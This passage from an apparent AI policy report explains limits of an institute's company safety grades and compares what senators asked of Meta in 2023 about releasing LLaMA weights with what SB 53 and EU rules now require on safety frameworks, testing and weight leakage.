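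The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't account for Z.AI's framework, Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 or DeepSeek's release policy, which all came later. Only five companies answered the institute's survey, so a low grade may partly reflect a lack of response. The reviewers chose how to weight the evidence, and their individual grades are confidential. The indicators also include whether a company took part in the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, but these don't measure how well a company tests its models. The risk-assessment grades are more useful here than the overall ranking.

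### What the senators asked for

Some of what Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked of Meta in 2023 has since become law for the largest developers. Companies covered by SB 53 must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments, and the EU requires developers to test models with systemic risk before releasing them.

No law yet requires a developer to publish an estimate of how likely its weights are to spread beyond approved recipients, to disclose how many people it approved and by what criteria, or to explain why an API or a sandbox would not have served them. Signatories to the EU Code are expected to publish their criteria for selecting some outside evaluators, but not their criteria for approving gated downloads in general.

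If a company today shared a model trained with as much computing power as LLaMA, the model would fall far below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it would have used less than a hundredth of the computing power that triggers SB 53. EU law would require the company to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. But unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk, none of these laws would require the company to assess what might happen if the weights leaked.
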